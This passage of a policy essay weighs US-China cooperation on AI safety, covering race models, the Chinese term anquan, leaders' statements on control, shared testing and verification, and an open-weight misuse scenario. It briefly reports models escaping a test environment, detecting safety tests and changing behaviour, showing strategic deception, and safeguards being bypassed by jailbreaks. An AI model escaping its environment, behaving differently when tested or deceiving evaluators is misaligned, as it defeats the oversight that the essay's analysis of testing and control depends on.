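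The reliability of these thresholds depends on the estimates used to calculate them. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes, and such estimates are little more than informed guesses. Roussel and colleagues also assume that each state values winning and avoiding catastrophe as much as the other does, so the states differ in ability but not in need. They expect that differing beliefs about the danger would matter but leave that for later work.

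The simple game also assumes that there are only two players, that each chooses once between two extremes, and that neither makes mistakes. In practice, a third country could also race. The game treats each country as one person, but a president facing an election and a company facing its investors may have different incentives.

Some of these omissions make cooperation look harder than it is. Suppose the countries play the original prisoner's dilemma many times, and each responds to a rush by rushing in every later round. A country that rushes then gains one point now and loses one point in each later round. Cooperation is stable if both countries give each round at least half the weight of the round before. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also models a race as a series of steps. But if one side expects to win a decisive advantage soon, it has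 little reason to care about later rounds.

The case for an agreement also depends on who suffers from an accident. *To regulate or not* (2019), which presents an earlier model of this kind, assumes that the risk from unsafe development falls only on the developer that takes it. Roussel and colleagues assume that everyone suffers. If an accident harmed only the country that caused it, countries would have much less reason to make an agreement.

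### What the two sides have written

In all these models, both countries are assumed to mean the same thing by "careful". When they don't, the problem is less like a race and more like two friends choosing a coffee shop, an example from Roussel and colleagues. Each friend has a different favourite but would rather go to the other's than sit alone. Meeting at either shop is stable, so the difficulty is agreeing on which one. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) similarly classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a trust problem, and standard-setting as a coordination problem in which each side sometimes prefers a different standard.

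Evidence can partly settle how far apart the two countries' preferences are. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares more than 40 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. The researchers read the documents in their original languages and coded them by the risks they cover and the ways of governing AI they propose, using categories adapted from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies. They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, support for involving many groups in governance, and the use of AI to improve safety.

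This overlap is good evidence that officials and companies in the two countries worry about many of the same things, but weaker evidence that they could agree on a rule. Almost everyone wants reliable systems, and two governments can both write about transparency while disagreeing about who should be able to see what. Forty-odd documents are also a small sample of what the two countries have published, and the choice of documents affects the result. The study came out in May 2025, before the American AI Action Plan and China's AI Plus, so it can't show whether the overlap survived them. A category such as "safety" may also hide a difference in meaning, even from someone who reads both languages.

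### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English, safety usually concerns accidents and harm to people, while security concerns protection against enemies. A translator into English therefore has to choose between the two words, even when the Chinese writer has left the distinction to the context.

Translators render the Chinese word *anquan* as both "safety" and "security". In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), uses "security", while a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety". Official translations are not consistent either.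 TC260, a Chinese standards committee, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* in 2024, and the English version has "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle.

The ambiguity can make agreement look broader than it is. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and some Western researchers saw it as evidence that developers in both countries agreed about catastrophic risks. The China Media Project (2025) thinks this agreement is partly imaginary. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to standards that the internet regulator released three months later. The standards require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and to guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standards treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat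 to state power.

The China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named no programmes and praised the government's efforts instead, while the third named some but added similar praise. One question to three models is a small test, but the answers are what one would expect given the standards. The answers don't show that the companies are indifferent to catastrophic risks, since a developer can censor its model and still worry about losing control of it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also finds that the standards focus on content the Party objects to, and questions how closely companies will follow them.

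But *anquan* does not always mean censorship. In July 2024, the Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI *anquan* in the decision of the Third Plenum, a major policy document. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) points out that they put this call in a passage about disasters, food and drug safety, and biological hazards, and dealt with online content elsewhere. This suggests they meant large-scale threats to the public. Sheehan told the China Media Project that Chinese leaders had previously used the term mostly for ideology and political stability, but that their usage was moving closer to the Western one.

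"Control" is ambiguous as well. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllable" AI can mean AI under political control, AI protected from hackers or AI that does not depend on foreign technology. Only some of these meanings concern a machine escaping human control.

The parallel American and Chinese glossaries are an attempt to deal with this problem, but the work is slow. Brookings added nine terms to the American glossary in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. A glossary also can't change the priorities of a government that cares more about political content than about accidents.

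### What Chinese leaders have said about control

For several years, Chinese officials have spoken about keeping AI under human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many of their statements. MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI, so it had a reason to choose encouraging ones. The table combines some of the statements MIRI collected with others from Sheehan's 2024 article and Xi's speech.

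| Date | Speaker or body | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Expert committee of the science ministry | AI should always be under human control | Sheehan |
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | People must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" | MIRI |
| October 2023 | Xi, Global AI Governance Initiative | AI should always remain under human control | Sheehan |
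| July 2024 | Party leadership, Third Plenum | China should set up oversight of AI safety | Sheehan |
| November 2024 | Xi, meeting President Biden | AI should not control nuclear weapons | MIRI |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | "Reckless competition" between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore | MIRI |
| July 2026 | Xi, World AI Conference | Governments should keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control" | Xi |

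The statements have moved up the hierarchy, from an advisory committee to the president, and have become more specific. According to Arcesati, the 2026 speech was the first time Xi is known to have mentioned loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. But it isn't clear that Xi meant what researchers in the field usually mean by the term, which is an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. The day before the speech, the Party's main theoretical journal published an essay that seemed to interpret human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

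One objection is that countries can make such statements without meaning them. In the game, a country that intends to rush does better if the other is careful, so it has every reason to promise care. Chinese leaders also had other motives for speaking. Sheehan notes that they could have signed the Bletchley Declaration simply to keep China's place in the talks. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, suggests in the DigiChina forum that as Chinese models approach the frontier, leaders want to show foreign audiences that China shares their concerns, particularly in countries where Chinese companies hope to sell AI.

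Rules that burden a country's own companies are better evidence than speeches. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in 2025 that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and not with the emerging risks of frontier models. According to another issue of the newsletter, a standards body's later guidelines for responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. The second version of the safety framework, from September 2025, pays more attention to loss of control and the abuse of open models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but a framework is still mostly a guide. So Chinese policy has been moving toward the positions in the speeches, but is still well behind them. American statements are open to the same objection, since the government's review of new models is voluntary.

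Recent Chinese statements also show the limits of the concern. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)).

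In December Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, rejected restrictions that would hinder progress and told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Yet in 2021 he co-wrote a paper warning that AI able to improve itself repeatedly would be catastrophic by default unless people took sufficient countermeasures. His positions may be consistent, because in 2024 he described general AI as a distant possibility, and a person can think a danger is extreme but see no reason to slow down for it yet. Chinese policy advisers also have a long-standing saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to *anquan*. Anyone who believes this will see falling behind as a safety problem in itself, and will see little value in being careful while the other side rushes.

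The statements are still useful evidence for the United States, because Chinese leaders have less to gain from rushing alone if they believe that losing control of AI would be a disaster for China. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in September 2026 that both governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue but that mistrust has grown (Tsinghua CISS). In terms of the game, mutual care requires both favourable payoffs and confidence in the other side, and while the payoffs have become more favourable, that confidence has fallen.

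Sheehan thinks talks can raise this confidence without trust. When officials say they take a risk very seriously, the other side can't take their word for it, but it can ask how they test for the risk and judge whether the answers show real understanding, which is harder to fake than a claim of concern. Sheehan accepts that understanding a danger doesn't guarantee that a government will act on it.

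### A shared minimum

An agreement on AI between China and the United States would not require them to have the same laws, though much of the worry about conflicting rules assumes it would. Their laws will stay different because many of China's rules conflict with American ideas about free speech and the limits of state power, and the Party won't give up control of political content just because American negotiators dislike it. A smaller aim is a shared minimum, in which each government agrees to prevent a short list of dangers and otherwise makes whatever rules it likes.

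The two governments have already agreed on one item for such a list. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, describes this as their first substantive joint statement on the risks of AI to national security (Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). Neither country had to change its laws on chatbots, privacy or copyright to reach this agreement. It is much clearer than a promise to keep AI "safe" or "controllable", because it specifies one decision and who must control it.

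Other candidates are more technical. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests discussing red lines, which are thresholds at which a system's dangerous abilities or tendencies call for greater concern. It also mentions if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model shows a certain ability. A country could adopt either within its own legal system. Xiao calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and prefers narrow subjects where both sides clearly share the risk, such as how to test models and define terms (AI Safety in China).

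A shared minimum won't be enough for everything. Samm Sacks, writing in the DigiChina forum, asks whether AI agents from different countries will be able to work together, and under what technical standards. As in the coffee-shop problem, agents that can't communicate are of little use to either side, but each government would prefer its own standard. A shared minimum doesn't settle which standard to use.

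Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and binding agreements would be a bonus. Different needs do little harm to this kind of cooperation. But countries least need an agreement on measures they would take anyway. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen takes little away from a country's lead, so the two countries can do it in parallel and compare results. Delaying a powerful model for six months could take away much more, and neither country is likely to do it without some assurance about what the other will do. With a delay like this, different needs help only if both governments, including the one that is ahead, would rather hold back together than win alone.

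## How cooperation between rivals could make AI safer

Each country would give something up by delaying a powerful model, so the case for delaying together depends on how much harm it would prevent. The third premise is that some harms from AI cross borders and that cooperation can reduce them. It is fairly easy to show that some harms cross borders, but harder to show that cooperation can reduce them, because countries can also reduce these harms separately, and because rivals have done so little together on AI safety that there are almost no results to examine.

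### Which harms cross borders

Countries need to cooperate on harms that they can't prevent with their own laws. Cyberattacks are one example, since the attacker can be anywhere. In July 2026 two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the best closed models completed it in six or seven of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way through, so the result applies to small, poorly defended systems, which are common and often found in clinics, schools and town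 halls.

AI that helps people make biological weapons also endangers other countries, because an epidemic can cross borders. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and these tests provide less evidence about those.

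The evidence on loss of control is weaker. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, August 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government environment for cyber tests, and that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in similar breaches. These incidents fell far short of a model escaping human control altogether. Still, Chinese and American companies have the same problem, and a model that got out of one company's systems could copy itself to computers anywhere.

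Military accidents almost always affect other countries. Xiao worries that a government could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack, especially in a crisis. The United States and China would both benefit from avoiding such misunderstandings, but they have much less reason to give up the technology. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown flaws in software, are also useful to armies and spies, and that neither country is likely to renounce them.

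Many other harms fall mostly within one country, even when the model comes from abroad. A court can order a bank to stop using a biased model, and a regulator can fine the maker of a chatbot that harms children. Governments can also respond to job losses without help from Beijing or Washington. Fraud and false information are in between, because police can pursue a local fraudster but often can't reach one overseas. The third premise therefore supports cooperating on a few dangers but gives no reason for common rules on everything else.

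### What the two sides could exchange

The most common proposal is to exchange methods for testing models. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) suggests starting there because the tests are new, technically difficult and hardly standardised, and because models keep changing after release. A company that doesn't know its model can help with an attack has no reason to guard against it. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, Knight and Singer suggest that the two countries share how they look for dangers but not what they find. They could discuss how to organise red teams, groups that attack a model to find its weaknesses, and how to use other AI models to carry out the attacks.

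They could also discuss "wet-lab proxy studies", in which researchers with different levels of expertise attempt a harmless stand-in for dangerous laboratory work. The organisers measure whether people with AI help do it faster or more accurately than people with only the published literature. This is better evidence of real danger than a written test. Knight and Singer would let the two sides compare their laboratory security and choice of harmless tasks, but not the methods experts use to get help out of a model.

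The methods they would hold back largely determine how good a test is. A clumsy tester may decide that a model is harmless when a skilled one would get dangerous help from it. But a technique that draws more out of a model in a test can also improve the product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and which developers have since built into some of their models. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability, so that a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. That seems right in principle, but nobody can measure safety or capability in percentages like these.

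Even a good test can fail if the model recognises it. The research company Neo Research found that some Chinese models can detect safety tests and change their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Two countries that used the same testing method would miss the same problems.

Knight and Singer would also share safeguards, but only those that work from outside the model, such as filters that block harmful answers and limits on what an agent may do. Companies can discuss these tools without revealing how they build their models. But the tools usually run on the company's own servers, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Since most Chinese models are open, the safeguards that are easiest to share would do little for the models that worry American officials most. In *How the US and China can cooperate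 to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem and think the two countries should work on it together.

Wider safety research could also benefit both sides, since a discovery in one laboratory can protect models everywhere. China has more to contribute than it used to. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in a Jewish World Review column. In April 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met counterparts from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Singapore and agreed on common research priorities, including studying frontier risks and finding safer ways to build models (*Singapore's Vision for AI Safety Bridges the US-China Divide*). The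 agreement didn't require anyone to share unpublished work, which would be harder.

Common thresholds, set as red lines or if-then commitments, would do more than shared research. If both countries adopted them, a company would have less reason to fear that a foreign competitor would release a similar model without the same precautions. But thresholds only work if companies test whether their models have reached them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that, as of November 2025, Chinese laboratories knew about tests for dangerous abilities but had not systematically adopted them. It proposes adding the tests to China's existing emergency management system, which would let Beijing adopt thresholds without copying a foreign law.

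The two governments could also help protect closed models from theft. After the presidents met in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep such models away from "nonstate actors". A gang that stole a model's weights could run the model without the company's filters, and would only need to break into the company with the worst security. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for encrypting weights and for letting outsiders check a company's security without seeing the weights. Countries already share standards for cryptographic equipment while keeping their own systems secret. But better security would also keep out foreign spies, so intelligence agencies on both sides may support this less than their treasuries do.

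Mutual restraint is the most ambitious form of cooperation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a deal under which Washington and Beijing would renounce an AI race in 2029, halt frontier development in 2035, when AI would match the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models such pauses. Both countries gain from a pause and can spend some of the gain on monitoring each other, but each would gain more by secretly continuing development. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation sustainable for almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The exact duration depends on the model's assumptions, but the result suggests that a five-year pause would need very cheap monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore proposes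 building up to a formal agreement in stages, with secure lines of communication and trials of methods for checking how each country uses its chips.

### Which research is safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to decide which of these projects rivals could risk. They distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together, and use "cooperation" for both. They then take four areas of technical work:

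- *Verification* means ways of checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used.
- *Protocols* are written procedures and standards, including thresholds and common definitions of an AI incident.
- *Infrastructure* means shared computers and software for safety research.
- *Evaluations* are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

For each area, they ask whether cooperation could make the world's most advanced AI more capable, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give a rival a chance to commit sabotage. They rate each risk as minimal, moderate or in between.

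| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

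Research into verification rates well because verification confirms something that one side has already claimed. For example, checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular set of data reveals less than finding out what the data were. A rival could still hide a flaw in a checking tool to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing this risk by developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre would be riskier than the research, since they might learn about its hardware and security systems.

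Protocols get the lowest rating for every risk because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Infrastructure is riskier because a rival could use shared computers for other purposes or plant a backdoor in shared software. Testing can reveal secrets, because a good test of whether a model could help build a weapon or attack a power grid requires expert knowledge of weapons or power grids. Testing for false or biased answers is much less sensitive.

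The ratings are careful judgements, not measurements. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, and Chinese officials might be more worried about inspections or American influence over standards. Bucknall and colleagues also rate only the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits for later work. This matters because the risks and benefits may rise and fall together. For example, sharing a protocol that contains nothing new to either side is safe, but it may not make anyone much safer.

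So it makes some sense that Scott Singer, one of the 22, later proposed starting with testing, even though the paper treats it as one of the two harder areas. The proposal is to share how to test but not what the tests find, which would make much of the work on evaluations more like work on protocols. That lowers the risk but also gives up some of the benefit, since the secret parts of a test are often the ones a less experienced tester most needs.

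Bucknall and colleagues also report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has stayed in first place. Still, a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-authors. The safety figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they mostly describe the period before ChatGPT and the broad American chip controls. They show that scientists from rival countries can do open research together, but not that the research made any model safer or that governments would allow the same openness in more sensitive work.

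### What the two sides have tried

Chinese and Western government bodies do not appear to have published a joint test of a frontier model. Only Britain and the United States ran the joint test of Kimi K3. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, has reported a joint test of a DeepSeek model, but its partner was the Chinese company Ant Group, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run test exercises across several countries, but China was not a founding member.

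Chinese institutions have said that they want more cooperation. A plan issued at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai supported joint testing but did not name a government body to carry it out, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. In November 2026, researchers from Renmin University, a Beijing safety institute and the University of Cambridge led work on *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report that did not involve joint testing. It calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the results are comparable. It also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

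There is almost no direct evidence that cooperation between these rivals makes AI safer, though nobody has found that it fails either. The case for it depends on reasoning about how the mechanisms would work and on experience with other technologies.

There is better evidence that the two countries can reach similar conclusions separately. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for seven kinds of frontier risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs of strategic deception in several. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his own company's. When two teams with different loyalties find the same danger, their governments have more reason to believe it is real. But the example somewhat weakens the third premise, because the two teams reached similar results without any deal between their governments.

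The safeguards on Chinese models have mostly done poorly in tests by Western researchers. Knight and Singer cite American government research in which common techniques for getting around safeguards worked on a DeepSeek model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American test. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure those models' full abilities, so that test can't show which country's safeguards are better.

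Safeguards also differ among Chinese companies. In Neo Research's tests, a three-year-old trick worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on models from Alibaba and Moonshot. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses almost all direct requests for help with an attack, but Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that users can still get around its protections. In 2025, CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, though it kept most of the detailed results anonymous.

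People draw opposite conclusions from such findings. Knight and Singer see them as a reason to help China build better safeguards. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* cites five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025 and argues that the United States should restrict those models and try to weaken the companies that make them. Chinese officials who read both may well wonder whether an American safety test is meant to help China or to prepare for a ban.

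### An open-weight model misused abroad

Cooperation would matter most when a model released in one country could be used to attack another. Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computer networks, and criminals in a third country use it to attack American hospitals. An American open model could equally be used to attack Chinese hospitals. The release of Kimi K3 shows how the early steps might go, although there is no suggestion that anyone has used it for such an attack.

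*The company tests the model.* If its tests are poor, it may not find out what the model can do, so shared test methods would help. Foreign governments can also run tests on their own. AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights. But they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. With Moonshot's cooperation, they might have started earlier and tested more.

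*The company decides whether to publish the weights.* With a common threshold, it would know which results should delay the release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 without one, as TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack* reported. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. It never gained full control of its target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, whereas those models did so in 20 on average. The gap gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses with a closed model before attackers have an equally good open one. However, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at only four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If it keeps shrinking, a threshold with an agreed delay would become more valuable.

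Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes that the United States require platforms such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open models have passed American safety tests before hosting them. The United States could do this without China, and it might stop careless users, but determined criminals would look for the models elsewhere. If China imposed a similar requirement, they would have fewer places to look, but they would need only one copy on an unregulated site.

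*The criminals remove the safeguards.* The company gave the model away, so neither filters on its servers nor protection against theft would help. Only safeguards that survive changes to the weights would help, and researchers don't yet know how to make reliable ones. Joint research on them would have had to succeed before the release.

Once the attack begins, the hospitals' own security matters more than anything diplomats can do. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026. That channel might help Washington establish that it is dealing with criminals and not the Chinese state. After the attack, the two countries could share what they learned so that other developers test for the same ability. They could not recall the open model, whereas the owner of a closed model could cut off the attackers' accounts.

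In this example, cooperation helps most before the company publishes the weights. That weakens an otherwise appealing argument in The Wire China by Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026). They want the two governments to start with open-weight models because anyone can inspect them, so neither side has to trust the other. Inspection does remove the need for trust, but outsiders can inspect the weights only once they are public, and by then criminals can have them too. Inspection would still help the two countries agree on standards for the next model. Loke and Casper suggest a technical working group that could develop such standards, and they warn both governments not to use them against each other.

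Such standards would have to exempt most open models. MacCarthy and Schonander think Beijing would see American pressure to restrict these models as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies, and Washington's policy is to encourage open models. But attitudes in China may be shifting. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for more open-source development but also warned about the speed of AI's progress. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggests that some limits may now be necessary.

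### How far each country can get alone

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" would avoid most of the difficulties of a deal, because the two governments would meet only to share what they have learned. The United States could share its longer experience of testing frontier models. China could explain how it registers and tests models, labels AI-generated content and regulates companion chatbots, all of which it has done without greatly slowing its companies down. Sheehan doesn't want the United States to copy these rules but thinks it could learn from how Chinese regulators write and update them.

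MacCarthy and Schonander support a narrow version of this approach, starting with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Experts would meet regularly, and neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model, because each country would have kept humans in control of its weapons anyway. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for a broader agreement that would put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism with red lines for matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for the next round of talks.

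A case from genetics offers some support for the parallel approach. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer note that many of China's rules now match those of Europe and North America, at least on paper. China made these changes without a treaty, but it had strong domestic reasons to act, since the scandal involved Chinese children and damaged the reputation of Chinese science.

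Countries have less reason to prevent harm when much of it falls on others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution costs a country $10 billion and prevents $8 billion of expected harm at home and another $8 billion in a rival country. A country that acts alone loses $2 billion, so it has no incentive to act. If both act, each spends $10 billion and avoids $16 billion in harm, a gain of $6 billion. Sharing information can't produce this result, because each country would still be $2 billion better off leaving the precaution to the other, so they need an agreement that each can verify the other is following.

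Now suppose the precaution costs only 3. Each country gains 5 by taking it alone, so they don't need a deal. But a government that doesn't understand the danger may think the precaution would prevent only 2 units of harm at home and decide against it. Talks with foreign experts could correct this mistake. Safety in parallel can therefore do the most good where precautions cost little and governments fail to take them mainly because they don't understand the danger.

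This argument also assumes that each side will be reassured by what it learns. Sheehan argues that without information, leaders will assume the other country is racing recklessly, but talks could confirm that it is. An American official who learned that a Chinese laboratory had no serious tests for biological risks might conclude that the United States should hurry.

The two governments' own plans are closest to the parallel approach. Bessent said in November 2026 that their talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Sheehan accepts that this approach may not be enough and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. They could do so only if they already had ways to check an agreement, and those take years to develop. Bucknall and colleagues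 think research on verification carries fairly little risk, so the two countries could begin it long before either is ready to promise anything.

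## What including China could cost

Research on verification may have few drawbacks, but most of what the two countries could do together has some. The fourth premise is that the benefits outweigh them. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, makes the most forceful case against this premise. Just before the presidents met in May 2026, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith and saw safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He would still hold the talks, provided they covered only safety.

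### Technology that could leak

An American expert who explains how to make a model safer may also be explaining how to make it better. RAND gives several examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can be used to make a model respect freedom and equality or to make it follow Party ideology. A developer can use a test of a model's hacking skills to teach it to hack. Scientists study how models work inside largely to check that they are safe, but this research has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to a country that is short of chips.

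The usual reply is an example from the Cold War. The United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, which stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. But as McGuire notes, neither country ever helped the other develop its weapons. The United States also declined to share the links with Pakistan. American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had firmer control over launches, which would increase the overall risk.

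The comparison fails in one important way, because safety and capability are much harder to separate in AI. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, and an engineer can explain the lock without explaining the bomb. But the worry about Pakistan applies well to AI. An army that would never put an erratic model in charge of a weapon might do so once the model became somewhat more reliable, and RAND warns that such a system could still fail and start a crisis.

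Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND accepts this but thinks even a few months' delay could matter if AI starts to advance much faster. The extra leakage from talks also has to be compared with what already gets out. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. China called the charge groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). If the agencies are right, Chinese companies are learning far more from American products than they would from a committee of safety officials.

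Leakage is therefore a weak objection to talks about procedures. RAND thinks the United States could gain from some of them, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required companies to report incidents, while Americans were still debating how to do this. Leakage is a much stronger objection to sharing tests for biological or nuclear dangers, because Bucknall and colleagues warn that this can reveal national security secrets.

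### Promises that China might not keep

Truss made this objection to the Bletchley invitation, and later critics have supplied evidence for it. McGuire says that at the Geneva talks in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts to set out the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (The Economist, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said the Chinese side refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted those controls. However, sending diplomats to a first meeting isn't in itself bad faith, and in 2026 the United States put its own treasury secretary in charge.

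McGuire also calls China's record on arms control commitments poor, without listing the ones it broke. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, gives more specific cases in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Kimmel describes the promise as short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on each side's "intent" and neither trusted the other to judge that. In 2023, when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary called his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

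Former American officials who have negotiated with China expect little from talks on AI. Kimmel asked seven of them to rate twelve topics for an AI dialogue, and they gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. Six participants in unofficial "Track 2" talks were more hopeful about almost everything. Both groups are tiny and drawn mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but we would expect this difference if experience of official talks lowers people's hopes.

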